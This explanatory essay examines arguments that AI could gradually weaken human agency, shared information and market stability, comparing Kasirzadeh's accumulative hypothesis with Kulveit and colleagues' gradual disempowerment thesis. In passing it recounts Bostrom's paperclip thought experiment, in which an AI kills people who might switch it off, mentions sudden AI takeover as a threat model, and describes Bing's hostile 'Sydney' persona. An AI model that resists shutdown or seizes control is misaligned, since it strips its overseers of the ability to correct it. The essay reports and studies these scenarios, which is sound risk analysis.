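# Gradual disempowerment by AI: the erosion of human agency, shared information and market stability

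## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether many limited harms could leave a society unable to withstand a shock or control its own direction before anything dramatic happens. These harms are fairly ordinary: people hand over to AI decisions they used to make themselves, forgeries circulate among genuine reports, and automated trading worsens market falls.

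Most earlier work on AI catastrophe concerned a sudden event, usually a takeover by a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), also describes a slower route, in which small disruptions weaken a society until some trigger causes it to collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes another, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles in running them. Both papers present the end point as an existential catastrophe, a much stronger claim than that AI does some damage.

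### Existential risk and limited harm

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Kasirzadeh narrows it to human beings. The narrower definition suits a question about people losing control because it counts a future that goes well only for machines as a loss.

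Extinction is one way this could happen. Bostrom also lists permanent stagnation, which includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches its full technological powers but in a way that is bad beyond repair. A rich, technically advanced world in which people had no say would come closest to flawed realisation.

Researchers usually distinguish existential harms from limited ones by how far they reach and whether people can recover from them. Bostrom plotted harms on a grid by scope, from a single person to almost all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible to crushing. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm. A recession in one country is also endurable but affects many more people. A short-lived global tyranny is crushing and affects the whole world, but it is not existential because it ends.

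A lower-severity disruption is a harm that, taken alone, is limited in reach or recoverable, such as a spell of market instability or a loss of trust in news. Bostrom's grid classifies harms one at a time, so it doesn't show what a hundred endurable harms would do to the same society. Kasirzadeh makes a related complaint that researchers on AI risk have treated social harms and existential risks as separate categories and have paid little attention to how one might turn into the other.

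After surveying the alternative definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) says it is not completely clear what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to. One choice she discusses is whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value (roughly, how good the future is likely to be). Sudden extinction meets both definitions, but a slow decline may meet only one. A decline that made recovery very unlikely, but still possible, would destroy most of the expected value while arguably leaving the potential in place.

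### Agency, information and markets

Kasirzadeh's long list of limited harms from AI includes cyberattacks, surveillance, discrimination and job losses. Three areas most directly affect whether a society can absorb a shock and correct its course.

Human agency is people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them effectively. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot how to answer an angry message from her brother, send its draft unchanged, and realise a week later that she told him something she never believed.

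Epistemic health is how well a society produces, checks and shares reliable information, and how well people can tell what to trust. It depends on what Kasirzadeh calls epistemic infrastructure, the institutions and practices by which a society verifies knowledge and passes it on. These include everyday practices such as recognising a voice on the phone. Suppose a scammer clones a daughter's voice and her father sends money. Besides losing the money, the father might stop trusting calls in her voice and hang up on her months later when she really does need help.

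Market stability is the ability of financial markets to keep trading, pricing and lending through a shock without amplifying it. In an unstable market, trading programs at several funds might react to the same signal and sell government bonds within minutes of one another. A mortgage lender would then no longer know what rate to charge, and might withdraw its offer to a couple who were about to sign.

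People can fix all of these problems. The brother and sister talk it over, the family agrees on a password, and the lender comes back the following week with a new rate. The larger claim depends on whether such repairs keep pace with new problems.

### How small losses weaken a system

Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. A system can lose much of its resilience while still looking healthy, as a bank can before a run.

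Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in long-term loans, so it owns $5 million more than it owes. If it has to sell loans quickly, buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar. A rumour then leads depositors to withdraw $25 million. The bank pays out its cash and raises the remaining $15 million by selling loans with a face value of $18.75 million. That leaves $76.25 million in loans against $75 million in deposits. The bank's surplus has fallen to $1.25 million, but it can still pay everyone once the loans come due.

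The bank can withstand a run of up to $30 million. At that point it has $70 million in loans and owes depositors $70 million, so any further withdrawal leaves it owing more than it owns. Every remaining depositor then has good reason to withdraw too, because the last to do so will lose money. This is a tipping point, a level beyond which a small further change moves a system into a different state that is hard to leave.

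Whether the bank gets there depends on two kinds of feedback loop. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more of the same change. For example, withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a loss, and the losses frighten depositors into withdrawing more. In correcting feedback, a change provokes a response that reduces it. If a central bank lends more as the queue grows, the cash does not run out, and people stop seeing any point in queuing.

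If the same bank loses $2 million on bad loans over several years before the rumour starts, its customers notice nothing, but the largest run it can survive drops from $30 million to $22 million. (In this invented example, each million in bad loans lowers the limit by four million.) A $25 million run, which the bank would have survived before the losses, now ruins it. Anyone who looked only at the day of the failure would blame the rumour.

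Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) distinguish a hazard from the vulnerability it acts on and from the exposure, meaning the points at which the two meet. They suggest that vulnerabilities and exposures may contribute most to existential risk in the collapse of complex systems such as civilisation. In the bank example, the rumour is the hazard, the bank's thin margin is the vulnerability, and the exposure depends on how many depositors hear the rumour and can withdraw the same day.

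Steering relies on corrective feedback that people operate deliberately. For example, an auditor finds a bank's bad loans, the owners put in new capital, and the limit rises again. This requires accurate accounts and people with the competence to read them and the authority to act. In a society, these come from epistemic health and human agency. Losses in either could therefore do more harm than the individual mistakes suggest, because they damage the means of repair. A society could also lose the ability to steer without ever facing a run.

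### How widely people use AI

Small harms from AI can weaken a whole society only if many people rely on it for the things at stake. By 2026 a great many people did, though their reliance was uneven.

The best US figures on using AI for information come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, and six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. About half never used a chatbot. Using chatbots for news is much less common. In *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 10% of its international sample got news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% called AI their main source.

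Young people are more likely to ask AI for advice. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had done so (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Another Gallup survey found that one in four US adults used AI for information about their physical or mental health (HealthDay, 2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University estimated that 27% of internet-using US adults interact with AI socially. Of the 1,000 such users in its sample, 41% had used AI to explore major financial questions.

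The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81% of 352 surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level. About half (52%) were adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and 76% used models from one supplier, OpenAI. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own AI use, so these shares are probably higher than in the industry as a whole. Much of the activity was also back-office work, such as process automation, rather than trading.

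All these numbers measure what Liu and colleagues call exposure. Asking a chatbot for advice may improve or worsen a person's judgement, and the number of users cannot show which.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI is eroding society may mean that AI is causing losses of human agency, shared information and market stability, that these losses add up, or that the result cannot be undone. Each claim needs different evidence, and a good case for one does little to support the others.

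To show that AI causes the losses, we need to know how the same people, newsrooms or markets would have fared without it. Surveys rarely tell us. In the Gallup study of young people, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether AI had made them lonely or lonely people had turned to AI. The right comparison is not always obvious either. HealthDay reported that 14% of recent users of AI for health information said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, so for some of them the alternative to a chatbot may have been no advice.

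Any losses AI causes will add up only if they arrive faster than people repair them, or if damage in one area makes another area worse. A newsroom that falls for one forged photograph a year and tightens its checks within a week is probably stronger afterward, but one that meets a new kind of forgery every day may never catch up. Simple arithmetic shows where the limit lies for the bank, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a society. Kasirzadeh acknowledges this. She says it is a major challenge to build models that capture how the feedback loops shift and to test them against history and experiment. She also leaves open which early warning signs would show that a threshold is near.

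The claim that the result cannot be undone makes the risk existential. If a society grew weaker for a generation, suffered a terrible crisis and then rebuilt, that would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to last, because help can also travel through those connections. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that the loss would be permanent because people who can no longer command resources or influence outcomes would lack the means to regain their influence. This argument doesn't depend on a collapse, but it holds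 only if AI displaces people very thoroughly.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to accept. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that less severe disruptions can build up and weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence while the economy kept growing and without any visible breakdown. Others think a sudden takeover by AI systems, or by a small group using them, is the greater danger. Still others expect societies to notice the losses, resist them and adapt in time.

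## The view that small AI harms can add up to collapse

Kasirzadeh's March 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* makes the fullest argument that limited AI harms could end in collapse. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, that existential risk from AI lies in an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

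The decisive hypothesis is usually illustrated with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without malice, the system takes over factories and energy supplies to make more paperclips, and kills people because they might switch it off. Kasirzadeh thinks most earlier writers expected any AI catastrophe to be this abrupt. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a true existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". She compares the other route, in which small harms add up, mainly to climate change. Each emission of greenhouse gas is minor, but together they may change the climate irreversibly.

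### One powerful system or many ordinary ones

In the paperclip story, one superintelligent system causes the whole catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems, built by different firms for different purposes, each cause some local damage, and none of them poses an existential threat alone.

They also differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligent system could affect any part of society it needed to. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters of activity, such as advertising and news, or trading and credit. Damage passes between clusters only where they depend on each other.

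Finally, the accumulative catastrophe develops more slowly and less regularly than the paperclip one. In the paperclip scenario, each gain in computing power makes the next easier, and nothing holds the system's growth back. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative process as a zigzag, in which society partly recovers after each disruption but becomes more fragile overall. As society's capacity to correct itself shrinks, each new disruption is more likely to make existing problems worse.

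In a commentary, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, considers what this view means for safety. If AI research hit a technical limit and nobody ever built a superintelligent system, the paperclip danger would be gone, but the accumulative danger could keep growing. This is because it comes from institutions using AI everywhere, in connected ways and without suitable safeguards.

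### From a first disturbance to a sudden change

Kasirzadeh bases her account of the mechanism on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. The mechanism has four stages: a first disturbance, its spread through connected systems, amplification, and a sudden transition.

Suppose a bug in one lender's AI model gives the small firms in a town credit scores that are too low. Insurers and suppliers buy the lender's scores, so they start treating the same firms as bad risks. The disturbance has spread through connections that existed for good reasons. It then grows as firms that cannot borrow miss payments, which enter the lender's data and cause the model to lower their scores further. For a while, fixing the bug could undo most of the damage. But the town has passed a tipping point once its largest employer has closed and the younger workers have left, because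 accurate credit scores will not bring them back.

This invented example contains both kinds of amplification that Kasirzadeh describes. One is an error cascade, in which other systems build on a faulty output, as the insurers did. The other is reinforcing feedback, which began when the missed payments reached the lender's model.

She applies the same reasoning to the whole world, which she divides into economic, political and military systems. In her political example, a government increases AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Democratic institutions weaken with each round.

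Vredenburgh gives the best explanation of why people would not repair the damage along the way, using financial crises as her model case. During decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time this caused no visible trouble, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortfalls did not lead to stricter rules. A system that copes well with small shocks may not produce a problem visible enough to prompt correction until very late.

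The same history gives less support to the claim that such a collapse would be permanent. Hidden risks built up before the 2008 financial crisis, which did enormous damage. But governments and central banks contained the crisis, the financial system recovered, and regulators then made much more use of stress tests to find weaknesses in advance.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 to show how the harms might combine. She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

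By 2040, AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company. The assistants can also manipulate them, adjusting the pressure to each person's responses, and someone who has given way once is easier to influence the next time. Democratic governments watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian ones do. People assume someone is always watching, so they avoid voicing dissent. They have lost much of their agency to manipulation and self-censorship.

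Shared information is in an equally bad state. Convincing forgeries are so common that rational public debate has become nearly impossible. The institutions that used to authenticate documents now struggle to, and a private message may not come from the friend who appears to have sent it.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. These figures are invented for the scenario and are not forecasts. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technology and competing digital currencies. In financial markets, AI trading systems react to one another so quickly that they can turn small movements into large ones.

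In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and essential services stop. The already unstable markets collapse, and the economic losses lead to riots. Years of forgery and targeted propaganda have deepened social divisions, which make order harder to restore. Previously minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communication networks. Countries absorbed in their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

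Bad information and fragile markets have clear roles in this sequence. Distrust slows the repair, and the market collapse spreads the damage from the grid to the rest of the economy. The role of lost agency is vaguer, because Kasirzadeh does not explain what people would have done differently after the blackout if they had still been thinking for themselves. The scenario also has no lasting repairs, and Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that its feedback only ever reinforces the risks.

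### Would such a collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh first answers the objection that humanity has survived past collapses. She points to global connections, which do more to explain why a collapse would spread than why it would last. Her own example, COVID-19, was followed by recovery.

Historical work provides a better reply than the one she gives. In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp compares collapses from the earliest cities to modern Somalia and concludes that a global collapse today would probably be longer and worse than any before. Past collapses were regional, and ordinary people often benefited because they escaped taxes and domination and went back to farming. "After the fall of Rome, people actually got taller and healthier," Kemp says in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*.

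Going back to the land would be harder now than it was after Rome's collapse. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues point out in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that modern harvests depend on machinery, fertilisers and pesticides, and therefore on industry and trade that need electricity. They list cyberattacks as a possible cause of severe damage to the grid. City dwellers who turned to farming after a global collapse would have to feed a far larger population than Rome's without the supplies that make today's yields possible.

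There is good reason to think a modern collapse could kill a great many people and last a long time, but the claim that it would be permanent needs further support. *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* describes the effects of Rome's fall as lasting for centuries, though recovery eventually came, and suggests that a global civilisation could fall faster and be less able to recover. Recovery could still happen even if it is less likely, and Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse possible. She also mentions a weaker version of her view, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. The historical objection has little force against that version, and the evidence supports it much better.

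### Can anyone use the model?

The second objection is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, because nobody could track the combined effects of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. She argues that the paperclip story is elegant but ignores how AI interacts with real institutions, and that people who recognise those interactions can design better-targeted monitoring.

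She is right that her model is more realistic. But to use it, people need to know what to measure and which readings should worry them, and she leaves that to later work.

Accumulated harm is hard to measure even when one person uses one chatbot. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the assistant might keep confirming the same explanation until the person found it hard to consider another.

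Li and colleagues give three reasons why researchers could miss this. A gradual change in someone's confidence leaves no obvious record, unlike a dangerous answer, which a tester can copy and inspect. The cause is also hard to establish, as it was for the lonely young people in the Gallup study. Finally, researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period to study, and the average may hide a group who came to harm. Li and colleagues are right that these difficulties don't rule out the risk, but the difficulties aren't evidence for it either.

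*What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) lists failures that hit the United States within little more than a week in November 2026: a daylong Microsoft outage that affected millions of users, a nationwide halt to flights, failures at banks, a leak of JPMorgan Chase customer data, and trouble with internal systems at the National Security Agency. Officials found no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious, and the president blamed the flight stoppage on very old equipment.

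This looks like the accumulation Kasirzadeh describes, but it could equally be a coincidence. Her hypothesis requires each disruption to leave society less able to handle the next. The disruptions need not share a cause, so the officials' finding does not settle the question. Testing the hypothesis would require evidence that the airports and banks recovered more slowly from each failure than they would have without the others, which a list of incidents does not provide.

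Kasirzadeh sets no threshold at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous and puts the question outside the scope of her paper. She suggests only that historical trends, expert judgement and regular updating, among other things, should inform the answer. She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to think an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one, but she does not estimate the probability of either, so her conclusion gives readers little help in deciding which should worry them more.

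Without a threshold, it is also hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis allows for temporary recoveries, a good decade fits it as well as a bad one. One reasonable test would be to compare how quickly societies recover from shocks of similar size over the years. If societies that used more AI recovered as quickly as before, or faster, that would be evidence against a general loss of resilience.

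### The size of the trigger

In her introduction, Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could bring down systems that have become fragile enough. But the attack in her scenario is a major one, which might cause collapse even without the earlier damage.

In the bank example, a $25 million run ruined the bank only because hidden losses had already weakened it. A $50 million run would have ruined it even without those losses. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents may likewise be severe enough to cause collapse without earlier damage.

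Nothing on this scale has happened. In August 2026, Townsend's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* reported a serious attack, but it stopped only one plant. A senior US energy official said in March that the American grid was increasingly open to attack but had so far avoided a large-scale breach (McDonnell, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, 2026).

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that a cyberattack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is some 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record has caused. The attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario cuts off power to billions of people, at least twenty times as many as in GovAI's estimate.

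GovAI examined two ways of attacking a power grid: physically damaging critical equipment, and starting and sustaining a spreading blackout. The main difficulty in both is coordinating many different skills across dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than a single technical obstacle that AI might remove. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside an active conflict. An AI system that let unskilled attackers do it would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas. A catastrophe that required such a system would be somewhat closer to the decisive hypothesis, because one very powerful technology would cause much of the damage.

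Kasirzadeh has a partial answer. In her scenario, the attack grows out of accumulated small harms, because insecure household devices give criminals ever larger networks of hijacked machines, and each attack is a little more sophisticated than the last. Small harms can therefore help cause the attack as well as weaken its victims. But the collapse then depends heavily on one kind of harm, the loss of digital security. If engineers protected the grids, they would prevent this particular collapse whatever had happened to trust or the markets.

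Research on food supplies suggests a fairer test of her idea. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models five kinds of critical infrastructure, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. It found that a cyberattack on the US grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but that the country might avoid famine if people shared the food equitably. It also concluded that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse could lead to widespread famine if the grid needed a year to recover.

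The size of the shock explains most of the result in the year-long blackout, while the outcome of the smaller blackout after the cyberattack depends heavily on whether people share food. Rationing works only if most people believe the official figures and expect their neighbours to follow the rules, so a country that had lost that trust might starve in a blackout that another country would get through. Blouin and colleagues did not model a loss of trust, and famine in one country is far from an existential catastrophe. But a scenario built around a smaller blackout like this one would support the accumulative hypothesis better than MISTER does, because the earlier loss of trust would determine whether the country starved.

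### Many monitors and one central authority

Kasirzadeh proposes one framework that treats the two kinds of risk differently. For the decisive kind, she wants central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For the accumulative kind, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She would build on existing institutions where possible.

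This sharing is essential because each monitor might see only a minor problem. An energy regulator might record a few more faults in grid software, a hospital inspectorate some scheduling errors, and a financial supervisor a morning of unusual trading. If they compared records, they might find that all three problems began after the same supplier updated the same model. Without sharing, she argues, separate assessments can miss risks as they build up.

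It makes sense to monitor how people use AI as well as how developers build it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which uses a similar definition of accumulative risk, treats early prevention as difficult because people want generally capable AI for its benefits. Much of the prevention therefore has to happen later, as workplaces and public services adopt AI.

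The monitors still wouldn't know the thresholds, but stress tests offer a way around part of this problem. A central bank can estimate how a commercial bank's holdings would fare in a sudden shock without knowing exactly where the tipping point for the whole economy lies. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop comparable ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. A health authority might, for instance, have a hospital work for two days without its AI tools and count the delayed treatments.

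Even with good measurements, regulators would face a difficult decision. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a decision-maker should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. A regulator who applies it to one new AI system will usually approve the system, because the benefit is clear and the added risk is tiny, but may decide that caution is necessary when applying it to all such systems together. She argues that the principle does not determine whether regulators should consider the systems individually or together. Shared monitoring could at least show regulators the combined risk, but Kasirzadeh does not say who would have the authority to refuse a harmless-looking system because of the thousands already in use.

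## The view that people can lose influence without any collapse

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in blackouts, riots and war, so everyone in it would know something had gone wrong. In the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, people's loss of influence might never become obvious to everyone, because elections would still take place on schedule and every AI system would do what its owner asked.

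Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the argument in January 2025. A version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, a major AI conference, followed in July under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because those in charge need other people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and makers of culture. If AI filled those roles, that reason for serving people would disappear.

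Kulveit and colleagues trace earlier versions of this idea. Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks included a slow one, in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. He thought it could matter for policy even if it took a very long time, because near-term choices might determine whether the process began. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) tied a "slow-rolling catastrophe" to machine learning, which makes society better at pursuing whatever it can measure. A police force, for instance, might become very good at reducing reported crime without making anyone safer. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined automated companies that trade mainly with one another and eventually have no commercial reason to protect humans.

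### Choosing and being needed

People exercise explicit control when they influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. They also have implicit influence because institutions need them, without having to campaign for it.

Suppose a city council plans to close a district's only clinic. Residents can vote against the councillors. Even if no resident complains, the councillors may also worry that nurses and bus drivers will move away, leaving the city with less tax revenue and too few staff.

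Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They use "alignment" more broadly than usual, to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. In their account, implicit influence is a large part of what keeps a state aligned. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments that invested in education gave way to democracy after about two generations.

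Being needed has not always protected people, though. Slave owners needed slaves, and governments that needed soldiers have conscripted them. People gain influence from being needed mainly when they can refuse, which depends on rights, organisation and having somewhere else to go. The two kinds of control therefore support each other, and a society could lose the implicit kind through repression as well as automation.

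### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most people work for the money they spend. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want wages and the customer has earned some. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend.

AI could break this link by doing the paid work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. An AI system may be able to do both. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so their tastes have less effect on what companies produce. A strike also loses its force if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

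Managers would have good reasons to keep handing work to AI. A firm that requires a person to approve every purchase may lose business to a faster rival. Training an accountant takes years, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey minimum wage and safety laws for human staff, but they face few similar obligations for AI. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. If students stop training as translators because they expect AI to take the work, companies will find fewer translators and switch to AI sooner.

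Wages may give little warning that people are losing influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, pay rises at first and then collapses before automation is complete. A decade of good wages would be compatible with their argument, which makes it harder to test early.

### What the US labour share shows

The share of American income that goes to workers looks like evidence that the process has begun. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is everything earned from production, including profits, in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that this income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation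 that quarter, while corporate profits rose by $206 billion.

In 2026, US employees are on course to receive less than half of gross domestic income for the first time since 1929. Their share was 49.5% in 1929, 53.0% in 2021 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

A different official measure of labour's share has fallen much further, from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century, which is no longer true on this measure.

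The fall in US workers' share of income does not by itself show that people have lost influence, or that AI caused the fall. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. Chatbots came into wide use about two decades later. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists globalisation and weaker unions alongside automation as causes.

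Employees' pay can rise even as their share of total income falls. If total income grew by 6% in a year while employees' share fell from 50.9% to 49.6%, their combined pay would still rise by about 3% before inflation, but profits would grow faster.

The bigger problem is that the labour share measures who receives income and is a poor guide to who makes decisions. Many workers also own shares or pensions, though researchers disagree about whether owning capital would preserve people's influence. Conversely, the labour share could hold steady while managers handed hiring and investment decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to track figures that would measure influence much better: AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount those systems spend without supervision.

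### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues take culture to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media, and they treat it as evolving. People copy some ideas because they are helpful, as a good recipe is, and others because they exploit a weakness. Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it, so a practice that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited the harm it could do.

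The limit weakens once AI systems write, select and recommend much of what people read, and also talk to one another. An idea might then spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Critics, teachers and moderators would still try to steer culture, but they would have to respond to far more material, and it would change faster than they could learn to deal with it.

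People have ordinary reasons to let their influence shrink. An AI companion is patient and affectionate at times when friends can't be, and AI-made stories are cheap and fit each reader's taste. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who refuse to use it miss more.

The best example so far is a small one. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality known as Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, so the personality persisted through machines. But it first spread because human readers found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to suppress it, so people still controlled the outcome.

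The claim about culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Researchers can study whether a chatbot distorts one user's beliefs or choices, but that is a narrower question than which ideas survive across a society. It is also unclear how people would experience losing influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work and reach wide audiences with modern technology, while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish but have little effect on what happens.

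### The state

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its orders. AI could reduce all three needs. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, software could process claims and draft laws, and autonomous weapons and surveillance could do much of the work of soldiers and police.

Elections might continue, but voters and even ministers would struggle to understand the systems that carried out policy. People could lose even more influence if the state stopped needing their cooperation. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd today needs many soldiers to obey, and some may refuse, partly because they have families among the people they police. Machines would remove that obstacle, and better surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it started.

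Governments would adopt AI systems to keep up with rival states and save money. Systems that replace officials also wouldn't take bribes or build their own power bases, at least while someone controls them. Citizens might welcome the lower crime and faster services, and might be better off for a long time.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need relatively little from their citizens because they live on oil income. Political scientists call these governments rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government behaves when it no longer depends on taxing people's work.

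Suppose one government raises $90 of every $100 from taxes on its people and $10 from oil, while another raises $10 from its people and $90 from oil. If a national strike cuts tax payments in half, the first government loses $45 and must negotiate, while the second loses only $5 and can wait, as long as the oil workers keep working. The second government can also use its oil money to keep the army and the richest families loyal. Because its citizens pay so little tax, they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money.

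A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble an oil state. Its citizens would be worse off in one respect, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them too.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) counts Norway among the rentier states, yet Norway is a stable democracy with generous public services. It had elections and strong courts long before it found oil. This suggests that a government can gain a new source of income and still serve its citizens if they already have firm control of the government. But the Norwegian state still relies on Norwegians as taxpayers, officials and conscripts, so its example can't show what would happen to a democracy that needed its people for almost nothing.

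The comparison with oil states also fails because those states usually control the oil under their own territory, whereas AI profits go to private companies, many of them abroad. A country without a large AI industry could lose its wage taxes and have little to replace them. Its government would then be short of money rather than financially independent of its citizens.

Oil states are weakest as evidence that a loss of influence would be permanent, because other countries still depend on people. Citizens of oil states can sometimes emigrate, foreign governments can put pressure on their rulers, and a fall in the oil price can force those rulers to ask for taxes again. If AI replaced people everywhere, much of that outside pressure would disappear. The comparison with oil states makes it plausible that governments listen less to people they don't need, but it provides no example of a population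 that lost its influence permanently.

### How a loss in one area speeds the others

One natural reply is that these systems keep each other in check. If companies stop serving people, voters can regulate them, and if a government becomes oppressive, public opinion can turn against it.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI could likewise fund politicians who permit more replacement and media that make it seem normal, then use the extra profits to do more of both. Some of these links already exist, since companies that invest heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites.

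The history of tobacco also shows that societies can correct a harm. Over several decades, doctors, voters and courts brought about restrictions on smoking in many countries and a change in attitudes. The tobacco companies could not do without these groups. The argument that AI would be different depends on these groups having lost much of their influence before the correction begins.

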